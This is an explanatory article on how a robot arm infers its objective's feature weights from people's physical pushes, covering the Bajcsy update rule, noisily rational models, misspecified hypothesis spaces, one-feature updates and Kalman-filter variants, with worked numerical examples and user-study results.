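# Learning a robot's reward from physical corrections, and noticing corrections that no candidate reward explains

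## What does a push tell a robot about its objective?

Learning from physical corrections is a technique for changing a robot's objective while it works. A person pushes, pulls or twists the robot off its planned path, and the robot uses the contact as evidence about what it should optimise. The technique is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods use complete demonstrations to improve the robot's next attempt, but a physical correction comes during a task and is meant to change how the robot finishes it.

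Variants of one household scene recur in the research. A robot arm with seven joints carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. A person sitting nearby sees that the arm is holding the cup high enough that it would break if it slipped, so she pushes the arm lower by hand. When she lets go, the robot has to choose its next motion.

### A disturbance or a correction

For decades the standard answer was that the arm should go back to where it had been. The controller behind that answer is impedance control, which Hogan (1985), in *Impedance Control*, proposed for work such as drilling and grinding, where an arm and the thing it touches exert real force on each other. His idea was to control the arm's motion and also to choose its "disturbance response", meaning the force with which it reacts when something moves it off course. In the usual version the arm behaves as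 if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. A simplified controller of this kind, which Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, ran on a real arm, computes the motor torque as

torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

where K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and B the strength of the damper. When the person presses the cup down by ten centimetres, the arm gives way, with a resistance that grows as the gap grows. When she lets go, the spring term pulls the cup back up. A low K makes the arm feel soft. The softness is there for safety: as Abu-Dakka and Saveriano (2020), in *Variable impedance control and learning*, explain in their review, a controller that corrects every position error with full force can produce dangerous impacts, and a compliant one avoids them.

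Engineers can also make the arm respond to a push by stopping, slowing its planned motion, or going limp so that its motors carry only its own weight. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, pointed out that with all of these reactions, the robot resumes its original behaviour once the contact ends. Their force recordings show that a person who wants the cup low therefore has to keep pressing until it reaches the table.

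Bajcsy and colleagues argued that a push is an observation about the objective the person wants. The arm had planned the best path for the objective it was given, and the person watched that path and chose to change it. Unless she bumped the arm by accident, the arm's objective was not quite the one she wanted. Losey and colleagues made the argument in terms of probability. Treating a push as a random disturbance amounts to giving every possible push the same probability, whatever the person wants. The robot then cannot learn from the push, because an observation that is equally likely under every objective does not favour any of them. To learn, the robot needs a model in which some objectives make a downward push more likely than others do.

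A learning robot still uses impedance control and yields to the hand, but the path that the spring pulls it toward now moves.

How much a single push shows about a person's objective is debatable. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, notes that the decision to intervene is subjective and does not always coincide with task failure. The motion that follows may be an acceptable recovery rather than the one the person would like best. On that reading, the push in the kitchen shows that she prefers the lower path to the one the arm was about to take, but not how low she would ideally want it.

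### From weights to a path

The objective is a short formula built from features, which are measurable properties of the robot's state or motion. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses three features for the cup task, each summed over the time steps of a path. The efficiency feature is the squared speed of the motion, and the table feature is the distance between the cup and the table. The laptop feature is zero while the cup stays outside a sphere of fixed radius around the laptop, and grows as the cup moves further inside.

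Each feature has a weight, a number that determines how much it counts. The cost of a path is the weighted sum

C(ξ; θ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ)

where ξ is the path, Φ₁ to Φ₃ are its three feature totals and θ₁ to θ₃ are the weights. The robot looks for the path with the lowest cost. Some papers write the same thing as a reward to maximise, which only flips the sign.

A planner does this search. It is optimisation software that takes the weights and returns the path from shelf to table with the lowest weighted sum it can find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high path has an efficiency total of 4 and a table total of 10, and that a low path, which bends more, has totals of 6 and 5. Both stay clear of the laptop, so the third term is zero. With an efficiency weight of 1 and a table weight of 0.2, the weighted sum is 6 for the high path and 7 for the low path, so the arm carries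 the cup high. If the table weight rises to 0.6, the sums become 10 and 9, and the arm carries the cup low even though nobody has described a low path to it.

A robot that learns a weight, rather than memorising a corrected path, can therefore apply the correction elsewhere. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a robot that has learned from a correction near one table to stay close to it will also stay close to a second table. Mistakes spread in the same way. If the robot misreads one push, the error can change the rest of the motion, including parts the person had no complaint about.

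The robot arm starts with a prior objective, a set of weights that its designers chose or that it learned earlier, and uses it to plan its first path. Bajcsy and colleagues also treat these weights as the center of a statistical prior. Before any push, they consider other sets of weights less probable the further they are from the starting set. After a push, the robot adjusts its weights by comparing the features of the planned path with those of the path the push seems to indicate.

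Designers have good reason to expect that the prior objective will need changing. People want different things, and Losey and colleagues note that one person's wishes can also change between tasks or days. The company that builds a household robot cannot know how each buyer wants it to behave around a laptop.

### The objectives a robot can consider

Every choice of weights gives a different cost function. These cost functions make up the robot's hypothesis space, the set of objectives it can consider. Doubling all the weights leaves the ranking of paths unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues keep only weight vectors of length one. With three features, the hypothesis space is the surface of a sphere, and each point on it is one way of weighing speed, height and distance from the laptop against each other.

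The sphere contains infinitely many objectives, but they all use the same three terms. Suppose the person wants the arm to stay away from her body. None of the terms measures that distance, so no point on the sphere represents what she wants, although moving the cup lower, more slowly, or further from the laptop may happen to take the arm away from her. Bobu and colleagues call this misspecification, meaning that the person's true cost function lies far from every cost function the robot can express. The 2017 work had set the problem aside by assuming that the robot already has the relevant features.

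Keeping track of uncertainty does not solve this problem. A robot can hold a probability for every point on the sphere instead of a single best guess, and revise them all after each push. But because the probabilities must add up to one, the candidates that explain a push least badly gain probability even when every candidate explains it badly. The update only compares the candidates with one another, so it does not test whether any of them is right.

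### How likely is a given push?

To get from a push to a set of weights, the robot needs to know how probable that push would be if the person had those weights in mind. Nearly all of this research uses the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability but do not always choose the best one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, write it for pushes as

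P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β [C(ξᵤ; θ) + λ‖u‖²]) / ∫ exp(−β [C(ξᵥ; θ) + λ‖v‖²]) dv

Here u is the push, measured as the torque it causes at the joints, and ξᵤ, the deformed trajectory, is the path the robot assumes the person is asking for with that push. The term λ‖u‖² penalizes effort, because people would rather not push and prefer light pushes to hard ones. The integral over every push v the person could have made scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The effort penalty lets the model account for some of what Wang describes, since a person may reasonably stop short of her ideal path when reaching it would take too much force.

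The number β sets how closely the person's choices follow the cost. Suppose she must choose between two pushes with total costs of 9 and 10. At β = 0 the costs have no effect, and she chooses at random, with a probability of one half for each push. At β = 1 she chooses the lower-cost push with a probability of about 73%, and at β = 5 more than 99%. As β grows without limit, this probability approaches 100%, so the model describes a person who always chooses the best available push.

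*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled argument for this formula. It assumes that a person settles for a result that is good enough on average, and derives the probability distribution that adds no other assumptions about her. That distribution is the Boltzmann model, with a β that falls as she tolerates a larger shortfall. The derivation does not show that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to equally plausible alternatives, such as random-utility models, in which a person always picks the option that seems best but her sense of each option's value fluctuates. It argues that inferring what people value will require richer accounts of their limits.

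The choice of β also matters in practice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is especially harmful to the inferred reward. The robot then assumes the person is more precise than she is and interprets her accidental movements as preferences.

### Three reasons for a surprising push

Under the robot's current weights, any firm push is unlikely. The planned path is already the best one the planner could find, and leaving the arm alone takes no effort, so a satisfied person would most likely do nothing. When she pushes anyway and the cup ends up lower, there are three quite different explanations.

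The simplest explanation for a push is that the robot's reward weights are wrong. For example, the person may want the cup nearer the table, and the robot may already have a feature for the cup's distance from the table but give it too little weight. The robot should then increase that weight.

The push may also have been clumsy. The robot's list could include a fourth feature, the tilt of the cup. She means only to lower the cup, but an arm with seven joints is hard to steer by hand, and the cup tips as it comes down. Losey and colleagues describe this kind of mistake. A robot that treats the whole push as intentional will learn to carry the coffee lower and at an angle, when it should have changed only the table weight. If she bumped the arm with her elbow by accident, it should have changed no weights at all.

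The remaining possibility is that the robot lacks the feature the person cares about. In the example that opens Bobu and colleagues' 2018 paper, a woman pushes the arm because she wants it further from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance to a person. Her push also happens to change the cup's height, which the robot does measure, so it infers that she wants the cup closer to the table. It carries the cup lower for the rest of the task, which she didn't ask for, and still can't represent the distance she wanted.

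A push usually has more than one possible explanation, even when the robot's features include everything the person cares about. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) consider a person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop. The same movement also takes the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and a preference for any of these effects could explain the correction.

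The missing feature is still the most serious of the three problems, because further corrections can make it worse. If the weights are wrong, the right ones are still in the robot's hypothesis space, and further corrections can lead the robot to them. Further corrections also tend to cancel out clumsy pushes, as long as the person's slips vary from one push to the next. But when the feature is missing, the robot gains more evidence for the same wrong conclusion each time the woman pushes the arm away from herself and the cup drops a little. Designers also cannot count on such pushes leaving the known features unchanged. When Bobu and colleagues recorded people correcting a real arm, pushes aimed at something the robot did not represent still appreciably shifted the features it did represent.

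The robot also finds it hard to tell a clumsy push from one that reflects a missing feature. Based on the features it knows, both seem to come from someone with a low β, whose pushes have little to do with any objective on the list. The robot should still respond to them differently, because it can learn something from a clumsy push towards a lower cup but should leave its weights unchanged after the woman's push. Bobu and colleagues found a clue in how much effort people put in, since someone who only wanted the cup lower could have pushed it straight down. They later built this clue into an estimate called situational confidence.

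## How does the robot turn a push into new weights?

Much of the later work on physical corrections starts from an update rule that Bajcsy and colleagues derived in 2017. In the cost form that Bobu and colleagues use, the rule is

θ′ = θ − α(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

Here x_R is the planned path, x_D is the deformed trajectory, Φ lists a path's feature totals, and α is a positive number that sets the step size. A push that lowers a feature's total raises the weight on that feature, because the person seems to want less of it, and a push that raises the total lowers the weight. The 2017 paper derives the rule for reward, so it has a plus sign in front of α.

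Once the robot has the two paths, it can apply the rule with only a few multiplications. Bajcsy and colleagues derived the rule by simplifying a much harder problem, and each simplification affects what the robot can learn from a push.

### A decision problem with a hidden objective

The harder problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step while part of the situation is hidden from it. The robot can measure its arm's joint positions and velocities, but not the person's θ. At each time step the robot chooses its motor torques, the person may add a torque, and the combined torque moves the arm. The robot should keep the total cost of the task low, including the penalty λ‖u‖² on the person's effort. If it had θ, it would plan the right path from the start and the person would never need to touch it.

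The robot treats the person's pushes as observations of the reward weights θ, but the pushes also move the arm and add to the cost. A robot that fully accounted for these effects might plan to rely on her help, for instance by leaving her to lift the cup over an obstacle. Bajcsy and colleagues rule this out by having the robot use pushes only as information about θ.

In the original formulation, the probability of a push under a given θ grows exponentially with the push's Q-value, which is the total reward the arm would collect if it moved as pushed and then behaved optimally for θ. The robot has to solve a separate control problem to find the Q-value for each candidate θ, and there are infinitely many candidates.

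Losey and colleagues explain why the solvers available at the time were too slow for this. The robot must compute an answer within milliseconds, or at most seconds, while the person's hand is still on the arm. The state has two dimensions for each joint and one for each feature, so a seven-joint arm with three features has a 17-dimensional continuous state. Those solvers could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with four dimensions.

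The first simplification is to pretend that the robot will learn θ exactly at the next time step. The resulting approximation, called a QMDP, lets the robot choose a motion from its current beliefs and separately revise those beliefs after a push. However, the robot never acts to gain information. For example, it would not lower the cup a little to see whether the person objects, because it plans as if it is about to learn θ anyway.

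Bajcsy and colleagues then replace the robot's full set of beliefs with a single estimate, the most probable θ given the pushes so far. They also have the robot plan one complete path instead of a policy, which would specify an action for every state the arm could be in. The impedance controller then follows that path.

Losey and colleagues used simulation to measure part of the performance lost to these approximations. Their measure was regret, which is how much worse the robot's path scores on the person's true objective than the ideal path. When the simulated person behaved as the robot's model assumed, normalized regret was 0.55 for a robot that kept full QMDP beliefs and 0.62 for the simplified one. They call this difference negligible next to the gap between either robot and plain impedance control. But the simulated robot was a point moving in a plane, and the QMDP version had only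 two candidate objectives to choose between, because the full calculation takes too much computation in larger problems. Both robots also relied on the QMDP assumption, so the comparison does not measure what the robot loses by never gathering information.

### From a brief torque to a whole path

A push lasts a moment, but the features are totals over the whole path. To connect them, the robot works out what path the person might have wanted:

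x_D = x_R + μA⁻¹u

In this formula, u is a list with an entry for every joint at every time step. It contains the torque the person applied at the moment of the push and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A determines how the displacement spreads to earlier and later parts of the path, and μ sets the displacement's overall size.

The researchers build A from the differences between neighbouring waypoints, so that moving one pulls the others along. Without this spreading, only the pushed waypoint would move, leaving a spike in the path. For example, an invented path might have a fixed start, a fixed end and three waypoints in between, described only by their height. If A penalizes the squared difference between neighbours, a push that lowers the middle waypoint by 10 centimetres lowers the waypoints on either side by 5. The robot therefore interprets a push at one moment as a request for a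 path that dips gradually and comes back up.

The 2017 paper and Bobu and colleagues base A on acceleration, whereas Losey and colleagues report basing it on velocity, as in the example. Bobu and colleagues add that designers could instead obtain A by optimization or learn it from human data. The robot computes its features from x_D, so the choice of A can affect how much a push changes the weights. For the same push, a wide dip changes the height total more than a narrow one, and so can change the weights more.

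The deformed trajectory is a guess, because the person has touched only one point of it. It is also a better guess about where she wants the arm to go than about when it should get there. Bajcsy and colleagues say that learning preferences about timing would require another way of inferring the intended path.

The robot could follow x_D without learning from it. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. A robot that only deformed its path changed it slightly near the location of each push. A robot that learned from the same deformations replanned the rest of the path each time, and after four corrections it avoided the laptop on its own. The learning robot needed fewer corrections and less effort from the person overall.

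### From a path to new weights

With a deformed trajectory in hand, the robot can apply the noisily rational model to paths, with β fixed at 1:

P(x_D | x_R, θ) = exp(−θ·Φ(x_D) − λ‖x_D − x_R‖²) / Z(θ)

The product θ·Φ(x_D) is the cost of the deformed trajectory. The distance between the two paths is a proxy for the person's effort, since a harder push bends the path further. Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over every path she could have asked for.

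The robot cannot compute Z(θ) in time, so Bajcsy and colleagues use Laplace's method. This method treats the exponent as a quadratic function around one point, which turns the integral into that of a bell curve, with a known formula. They choose the planned path x_R as the point and arrive at

P(x_D | x_R, θ) ≈ exp(−θ·(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)) − λ‖x_D − x_R‖²)

Now the robot needs the feature totals of only two paths, and it already has both.

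The last ingredient is the prior around the starting weights θ₀, which takes the form of a bell curve:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α)

To find the most probable weights, the robot multiplies the prior by the probability of each push so far and takes the logarithm. Leaving out the terms without θ, this gives

−θ·Σ(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over the pushes. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

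θ = θ₀ − α Σ(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

Each new push adds one term to the sum, which gives the rule at the start of this section. Bobu and colleagues get the same rule by centering the prior on the current estimate instead of θ₀ and considering only the latest push.

The effort penalty does not depend on θ, so it drops out. Force still affects the weights through the deformation. A push with twice the torque bends the path twice as far and changes the weights by roughly twice as much.

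Adding up the pushes in this way assumes that they are independent given θ. But a person may plan two pushes together, with the second completing the correction that the first started. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops this assumption and infers the weights from the whole ordered sequence.

The rule also can't learn from a push about a feature whose total stays the same when the arm moves, because the difference is zero and the weight doesn't change. Ngui and colleagues make a related point about this whole family of methods, in which people give feedback only by moving the robot, not the objects around it.

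### An example with numbers

Suppose the robot arm is learning two weights, one for the cup's height and one for its proximity to the laptop. The numbers here are invented. The planned path has totals of 0.60 for height and 0.10 for proximity. The person pushes the arm down, and the deformed trajectory has totals of 0.45 and 0.12. The weights are 0.5 and 1.0, and α is 2.

| | Height | Laptop proximity |
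|---|---|---|
| Planned path, Φ(x_R) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Deformed trajectory, Φ(x_D) | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Difference | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| Old weight | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Change, −α × difference | +0.30 | −0.04 |
| New weight | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The height weight rises by more than half. The laptop weight falls slightly, although the person may have had no view about the laptop.

We can see what the planner does with the new weights by adding a third feature, efficiency, with its weight fixed at 1. In this example, the efficiency total is 0.30 for the planned path and 0.38 for the deformed path, which bends more. Before the push, the planned path had a cost of 0.70 and the deformed path 0.725, so the arm was carrying the cup high. With the new weights, the costs are about 0.876 and 0.855, so the deformed path, which carries the cup lower, now has the smaller cost.

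That reversal does not happen after every push. The rule always raises the deformed trajectory's reward relative to the planned path's, by α times the squared length of the feature change, or about 0.046 here. If the planned path had led by more than that, one push would not have reversed the order. The arm also may not follow the deformed trajectory, because the planner searches again among all paths and may find a better one.

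Losey and colleagues have the robot replan from the start of the task to the goal, even though it has already covered part of the path. If it replanned from wherever the person had pushed the arm, the planned position would always match the actual one, and the spring in the controller would never pull. The person would feel no resistance and could not tell whether the robot still planned to go somewhere else.

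### What stops the learning

Besides making the probabilities add up to one, the denominator Z(θ) keeps a small push from supporting a very large weight. Suppose paths are described only by their height, λ = 1, and the robot starts with no weight on height. Under the exact formula, a person with height weight θ is most likely to ask for the path to be lowered by θ/2. A push that lowers it by 0.15 therefore fits a weight of 0.30 best. A weight of 0.60 fits worse, because someone who cared that much would probably have asked for a drop of 0.30.

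The Laplace step removes this limit. In the approximate formula, the probability of the same push grows in proportion to exp(0.15θ), so a weight of 0.60 makes the push more probable than 0.30 does, and a weight of 6 makes it more probable still. The 2017 paper does not mention this, but its equations imply it. Only the prior still restrains the weights, and its strength stays fixed as pushes accumulate. In the worked example, a second push that lowered the path by another 0.15 would raise the height weight by another 0.30, and so would a third, however large the weight already was.

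For the same reason, the robot does not become more certain with experience, so the hundredth push has as much influence as the first. If the robot kept the full distribution that these formulas define, each push would move the distribution but leave it as wide as the prior.

The approximation also ignores what the robot could learn from the person not pushing. If she leaves the arm alone, the deformed trajectory equals the planned path, and the approximate formula gives that outcome the same probability under every θ. The exact formula would treat her inaction as evidence for weights under which the current path is good.

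Learning therefore stops when the person stops pushing, or when her pushes no longer change any feature the robot measures. This works well enough in an ordinary correction, because she is watching the arm and lets go once the cup is low enough, so how long she holds on affects what the robot learns. Bobu and colleagues would ideally run the cycle 60 times a second, but their planner is too slow, so the robot ignores further torque until it finishes an update. They describe a typical user who feels the arm change course during the push and then stops. They also found it helpful to restrict the range of weights, so that the cost function changed more smoothly.

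The step size α can cause trouble even when the person pushes in the right direction. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, treated the update as a dynamical system, with the person's true weights θ* as the point where it should settle. Writing g for Φ(x_R) − Φ(x_D), the direction in which the rule moves the weights, they showed that a push brings the estimate closer to θ* when

α‖g‖² < 2(θ* − θ)·g

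In the worked example, g is (0.15, −0.02). If the person's true weights are (1.1, 1.0), the left side is about 0.046 and the right side is 0.18, so the push helps, and the distance to the true weights falls from 0.60 to about 0.30. If her true weights are (0.6, 1.0), the right side is only 0.03, so the update overshoots and the distance grows from 0.10 to about 0.20. According to Mehta and colleagues, when a person over-corrects an arm that passes too close to a pitcher, the arm can alternate between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it, and never settle on what she wants.

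### What the prior objective contributes

The starting weights θ₀ determine whether the person needs to push at all, and how much the weights then have to change. If the person in the worked example wants a height weight of 1.4, the robot needs three such pushes if it starts at 0.5, but only one if it starts at 1.1.

The step size α in the update rule is also the variance of the prior, so it expresses how much the designers doubt their own weights. Designers who are confident in their weights should choose a small α, but their robot will then learn slowly from every user. Halving α in the example would double the number of pushes needed. The prior also has the same variance for every weight, so the robot revises the laptop weight as readily as the height weight, even if the designers were sure of one and guessed the other. A prior with a separate variance for each weight would give each its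 own step size.

The rule does not pull the weights back towards θ₀ after a push changes them. A mistaken change remains until another push cancels it, so the prior objective offers little protection against a long run of misleading corrections.

Designers could supply a more informative prior by treating their own weights as evidence of what they want. Bobu and colleagues describe one such method, inverse reward design. It assumes that the reward a designer writes leads to behaviour close to what she wants in the environments she had in mind. For each candidate objective, the method computes how likely she would have been to write that reward. The result is a probability distribution over her true objective.

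Suppose the designer tuned her weights in a kitchen with a table but no laptop. The height weight affected every path she looked at, so her choice is good evidence of what that weight should be. The laptop weight affected none of them, so almost any value would have looked equally good to her. The distribution would be narrow for the height weight and wide for the laptop weight. If the robot used it as the prior for physical corrections, a push away from the laptop would change the laptop weight a lot, and a downward push would change the height weight only a little.

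*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, explains why a robot can combine the two sources by treating stating a reward and pushing an arm as the same kind of evidence, a noisily rational choice from a set of options. The robot can then use the distribution over rewards it infers from the designer's choice as its prior when it interprets the user's push. With that prior, the simple update rule would no longer follow exactly, because it depends on a bell-shaped prior with a single width. The robot would have to approximate the distribution or keep track of all of it.

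Two methods make fuller use of uncertainty about the weights. Losey and O'Malley use a Kalman filter, a standard technique for updating an estimate together with its uncertainty. According to Bobu and colleagues, the robot then plans for the features it is confident about and avoids the ones it is unsure of. Mehta and colleagues use a prior to change the learning rule. In their pitcher example, the prior could encode the assumption that a person probably either wants the arm to avoid the pitcher or does not care about it, with little in between. Before the task, they simulate people with preferences drawn from the prior and train a neural network to adjust the update so that as many of these people's noisy pushes as possible satisfy the inequality above. In simulations and a user study, the adjusted rule gave more accurate estimates and less regret than the alternatives they tested. Designers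 must also supply a prior and a model of how people err, but the rule still beat the alternatives when only one of the two was accurate.

### Older rules of the same form

Two earlier methods used nearly the same weight update without a POMDP. The closer one is coactive learning, which *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed for systems such as search engines. The system shows a ranking, infers a somewhat better one from the user's clicks, and adds the difference between the two rankings' features to its weights. The weights start at zero, so the method has no equivalent of the designers' prior objective.

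Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that, under this rule, average regret after T rounds falls at least as fast as 1/√T if every correction achieves at least a fixed fraction of the possible improvement. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound, and no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Corrections that fall short of that fraction add a term to the bound that may not shrink with more rounds. The guarantee is also of limited use to someone pushing a robot arm, because it describes an average over many rounds and she wants the current task to go well.

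Their proof also shows that after T rounds, the squared length of the weight vector is at most 4R²T, where R is the greatest possible length of a feature vector. The system always shows the option that is best under its current weights, so a correction has to go against those weights to some degree, which slows their growth. The bound still increases with every round.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied coactive learning to robot arms. The robot proposed a path, and the user improved it slightly, for example by taking hold of the arm and moving a single waypoint. People found this easier than demonstrating a perfect path with a many-jointed arm. The robot used the correction to do better on later attempts. Early proposals could be far from acceptable, so users first watched them in a simulator. Bajcsy and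 colleagues' rule becomes the coactive rule if the deformed trajectory is the planned path with one waypoint moved. However, Bajcsy and colleagues' robot spreads the push along the path and changes its behaviour before the task is over.

The other related method is maximum margin planning, which dates from 2006 and learns from complete demonstrations. It looks for weights under which the demonstrated path scores better than every alternative by a margin, and a loss function makes that margin larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. Losey and colleagues note that their rule matches the online version of this method, with the loss function removed, if the robot treats each deformed trajectory as a new demonstration.

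*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the coactive rule in another way. It starts with a penalty that applies whenever the system's choice differs from the teacher's, then replaces it with a smoother penalty that is easier to minimize. The gradient of this smoother penalty gives the coactive update.

Many starting points lead to the same formula, which suggests that it does not depend on the details of the POMDP. This is weaker evidence that the formula suits real people, because the derivations all assume that the objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the correction is an improvement. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the second assumption for web search, using data from 16 students. Rankings inferred from clicks were better than the originals for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The best early evidence for pushes on a robot arm comes from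 the 2017 user study.

### The test with people

Bajcsy and colleagues recruited ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, to correct a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, and participants had to keep it upright. In another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with a learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control, and the order varied between participants.

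The researchers could not know what each participant preferred, so they chose the true objective themselves. Before each task, they showed participants the arm's original path and the desired path, and asked them to make it follow the desired path with as little physical intervention as possible.

With the learning robot, participants used less force and spent less time in contact with the arm, and the executed path came closer to the desired one. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). In a survey using a seven-point scale where higher is better, the average rating for how well the robot understood the participant rose from 1.70 with impedance control to 5.10 with learning. The rating for how little effort the robot required rose from 1.25 to 5.10, and the rating for collaboration from 1.80 to 4.80.

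Impedance control was a weak baseline, though. People have to keep holding such a robot in place, so almost any sensible learning should reduce their effort. The study does show that the approximate rule works on a real arm, quickly enough for people to benefit within a task of about 15 seconds.

Participants did not rate the learning robot as easier to predict. They gave the impedance robot 4.90 and the learning robot 4.70 for how easy it was to anticipate its response to a correction, and their answers about surprising responses did not differ significantly either. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Their comments suggest that the learning was hard to follow. One person said that after a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. This may be because a person can feel the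 arm move but cannot see the weights, and a small change in the weights can make the planner switch to a quite different path.

The tasks were also simple in a way that favoured the rule. In each one, the cost function had two features, the arm's velocity and the property that needed correcting, and the robot had only one weight to learn, so it could not attribute a correction to the wrong feature, however clumsy the push.

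## How does the robot separate what the person meant from what the push also changed?

In the worked example, the person pressed the arm down because she wanted the cup lower, but the update also reduced the laptop weight from 1.00 to 0.96. Losey and colleagues call this kind of side effect unintended learning.

One such change does little harm, but the changes add up if the robot updates its weights several times while she holds the arm. Ten updates with the same side effect would bring the laptop weight down to 0.60. She might then have to push the arm away from the laptop, which it had been avoiding before her first correction.

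### Updating one weight per push

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy and colleagues proposed updating only the weight of the feature that each push changes most. In the example, the height total changed by 0.15 and the laptop total by 0.02, so the height weight still rises to 0.80 and the laptop weight stays at 1.00.

The rule comes from a model of someone who wants to correct a single weight. Suppose weight i is the wrong one. If it changed slightly, the planner would return a slightly different path with slightly different feature totals. Losey and colleagues write these differences as

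Jᵢ = ∂Φ(x_R)/∂θᵢ

and reason that a perfect correction of weight i would change the totals in exactly this direction. Real corrections only come close, so the probability of the observed change ΔΦ = Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R) is

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

The absolute value is there because the person may want the weight to go up or down. The robot assumes she was correcting whichever weight makes this probability highest.

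To compute Jᵢ, the robot must work out how its best path responds to each weight, which is hard to do while someone is holding the arm. The researchers therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes that weight's own feature. Jᵢ then becomes a list with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the most probable feature is the one that changed most.

This shortcut works only if the features have comparable scales. If the designers measured laptop proximity in units one-tenth as large, the same push would change it by 0.20, and the robot would lower the laptop weight and ignore the height. Losey and colleagues avoid this by normalizing the features to the same sensitivity.

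The assumption that a person means to change one thing at a time is fairly plausible, because it only covers a single moment. Someone who wants the cup lower and upright can press the arm down and then turn it, and the robot will update a different weight each time. If she does both in one movement, the robot learns only one of the two changes she meant, and she has to push again. Mehta and colleagues call this slower learning the method's main drawback.

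The rule causes larger errors when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If she means to lower the cup a little but also tips it a lot, the robot changes only the tilt weight, whereas the original rule would also have changed the height weight. Some later methods use language to find out which feature she meant to change.

### The comparison with updating every weight

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation, with a point robot moving in a plane. The simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table and did not care how near it came to her. When her corrections were perfect, the robot behaved the same under both rules. The researchers then made her corrections noisy and biased, so that she tended to pull the robot towards herself while lowering it. On average, she had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and at 3.56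 when it updated one. When the robot updated every weight, she accidentally taught it early in the task that its distance from her mattered, and she used later corrections to undo that.

They then recruited twelve people from the Berkeley community, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, to correct a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The robot had features for the length of its path, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's angle. In one task, only the table weight was wrong, so the robot carried the cup too high but at the right angle. In the other, the table and angle weights were both wrong, so the cup was too high and also tilted. Every participant did both tasks with the one-weight rule and with the rule that updates every weight. The table shows how the one-weight rule performed relative to the other.

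| | Only the table weight wrong | Table and cup weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better (p < 0.01 across both tasks) |
| Table distance on the final learned path | Worse (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer (p < 0.0001 across both tasks) |
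| Force and time people spent correcting | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The one-weight rule assumes that only one weight is wrong, but its clearest advantage came when both were. In the simpler task, where only one was wrong, it left the cup at a worse height. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching task becomes more complex, and they say its value for simple corrections is still unclear. The height may have been worse because the robot discarded the height information whenever a push changed the cup's angle more than its height, but the study did not test this.

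The better weights also did not noticeably improve performance on the current task, as the path the arm actually followed had about the same overall regret with either rule. Participants still rated the one-weight robot as better at updating what they wanted to change (p = 0.031) and less likely to learn something they then had to undo (p < 0.01). They did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it the task.

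These participants knew more than an ordinary user would. The researchers told them which features the robot had, which rule it was using and how that rule worked. They did not tell anyone to correct one thing at a time, but a participant who understood the one-weight rule had good reason to do so. People who don't know the rule may more often combine several changes in one push, and the study can't show how well the rule would work for them.

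### Learning less about weights the robot is sure of

Under the one-weight rule, a push has either its full effect on a weight or none. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, let a push affect every weight, by an amount that depends on how sure the robot already is. Their Kalman filter stores a variance for each weight and also records how the errors in different weights are related. In cost form, the update is

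θ′ = θ − K(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

This is the basic rule with the step size α replaced by K, the Kalman gain. With only one weight, and leaving out a small term for preferences that drift over time, the gain is

K = hP / (h²P + N)

Here P is the variance of the robot's estimate, N is the variance of the noise in people's corrections, and h is how much the feature total on the best path would fall if the weight rose by one. After the push, P shrinks to (1 − hK)P.

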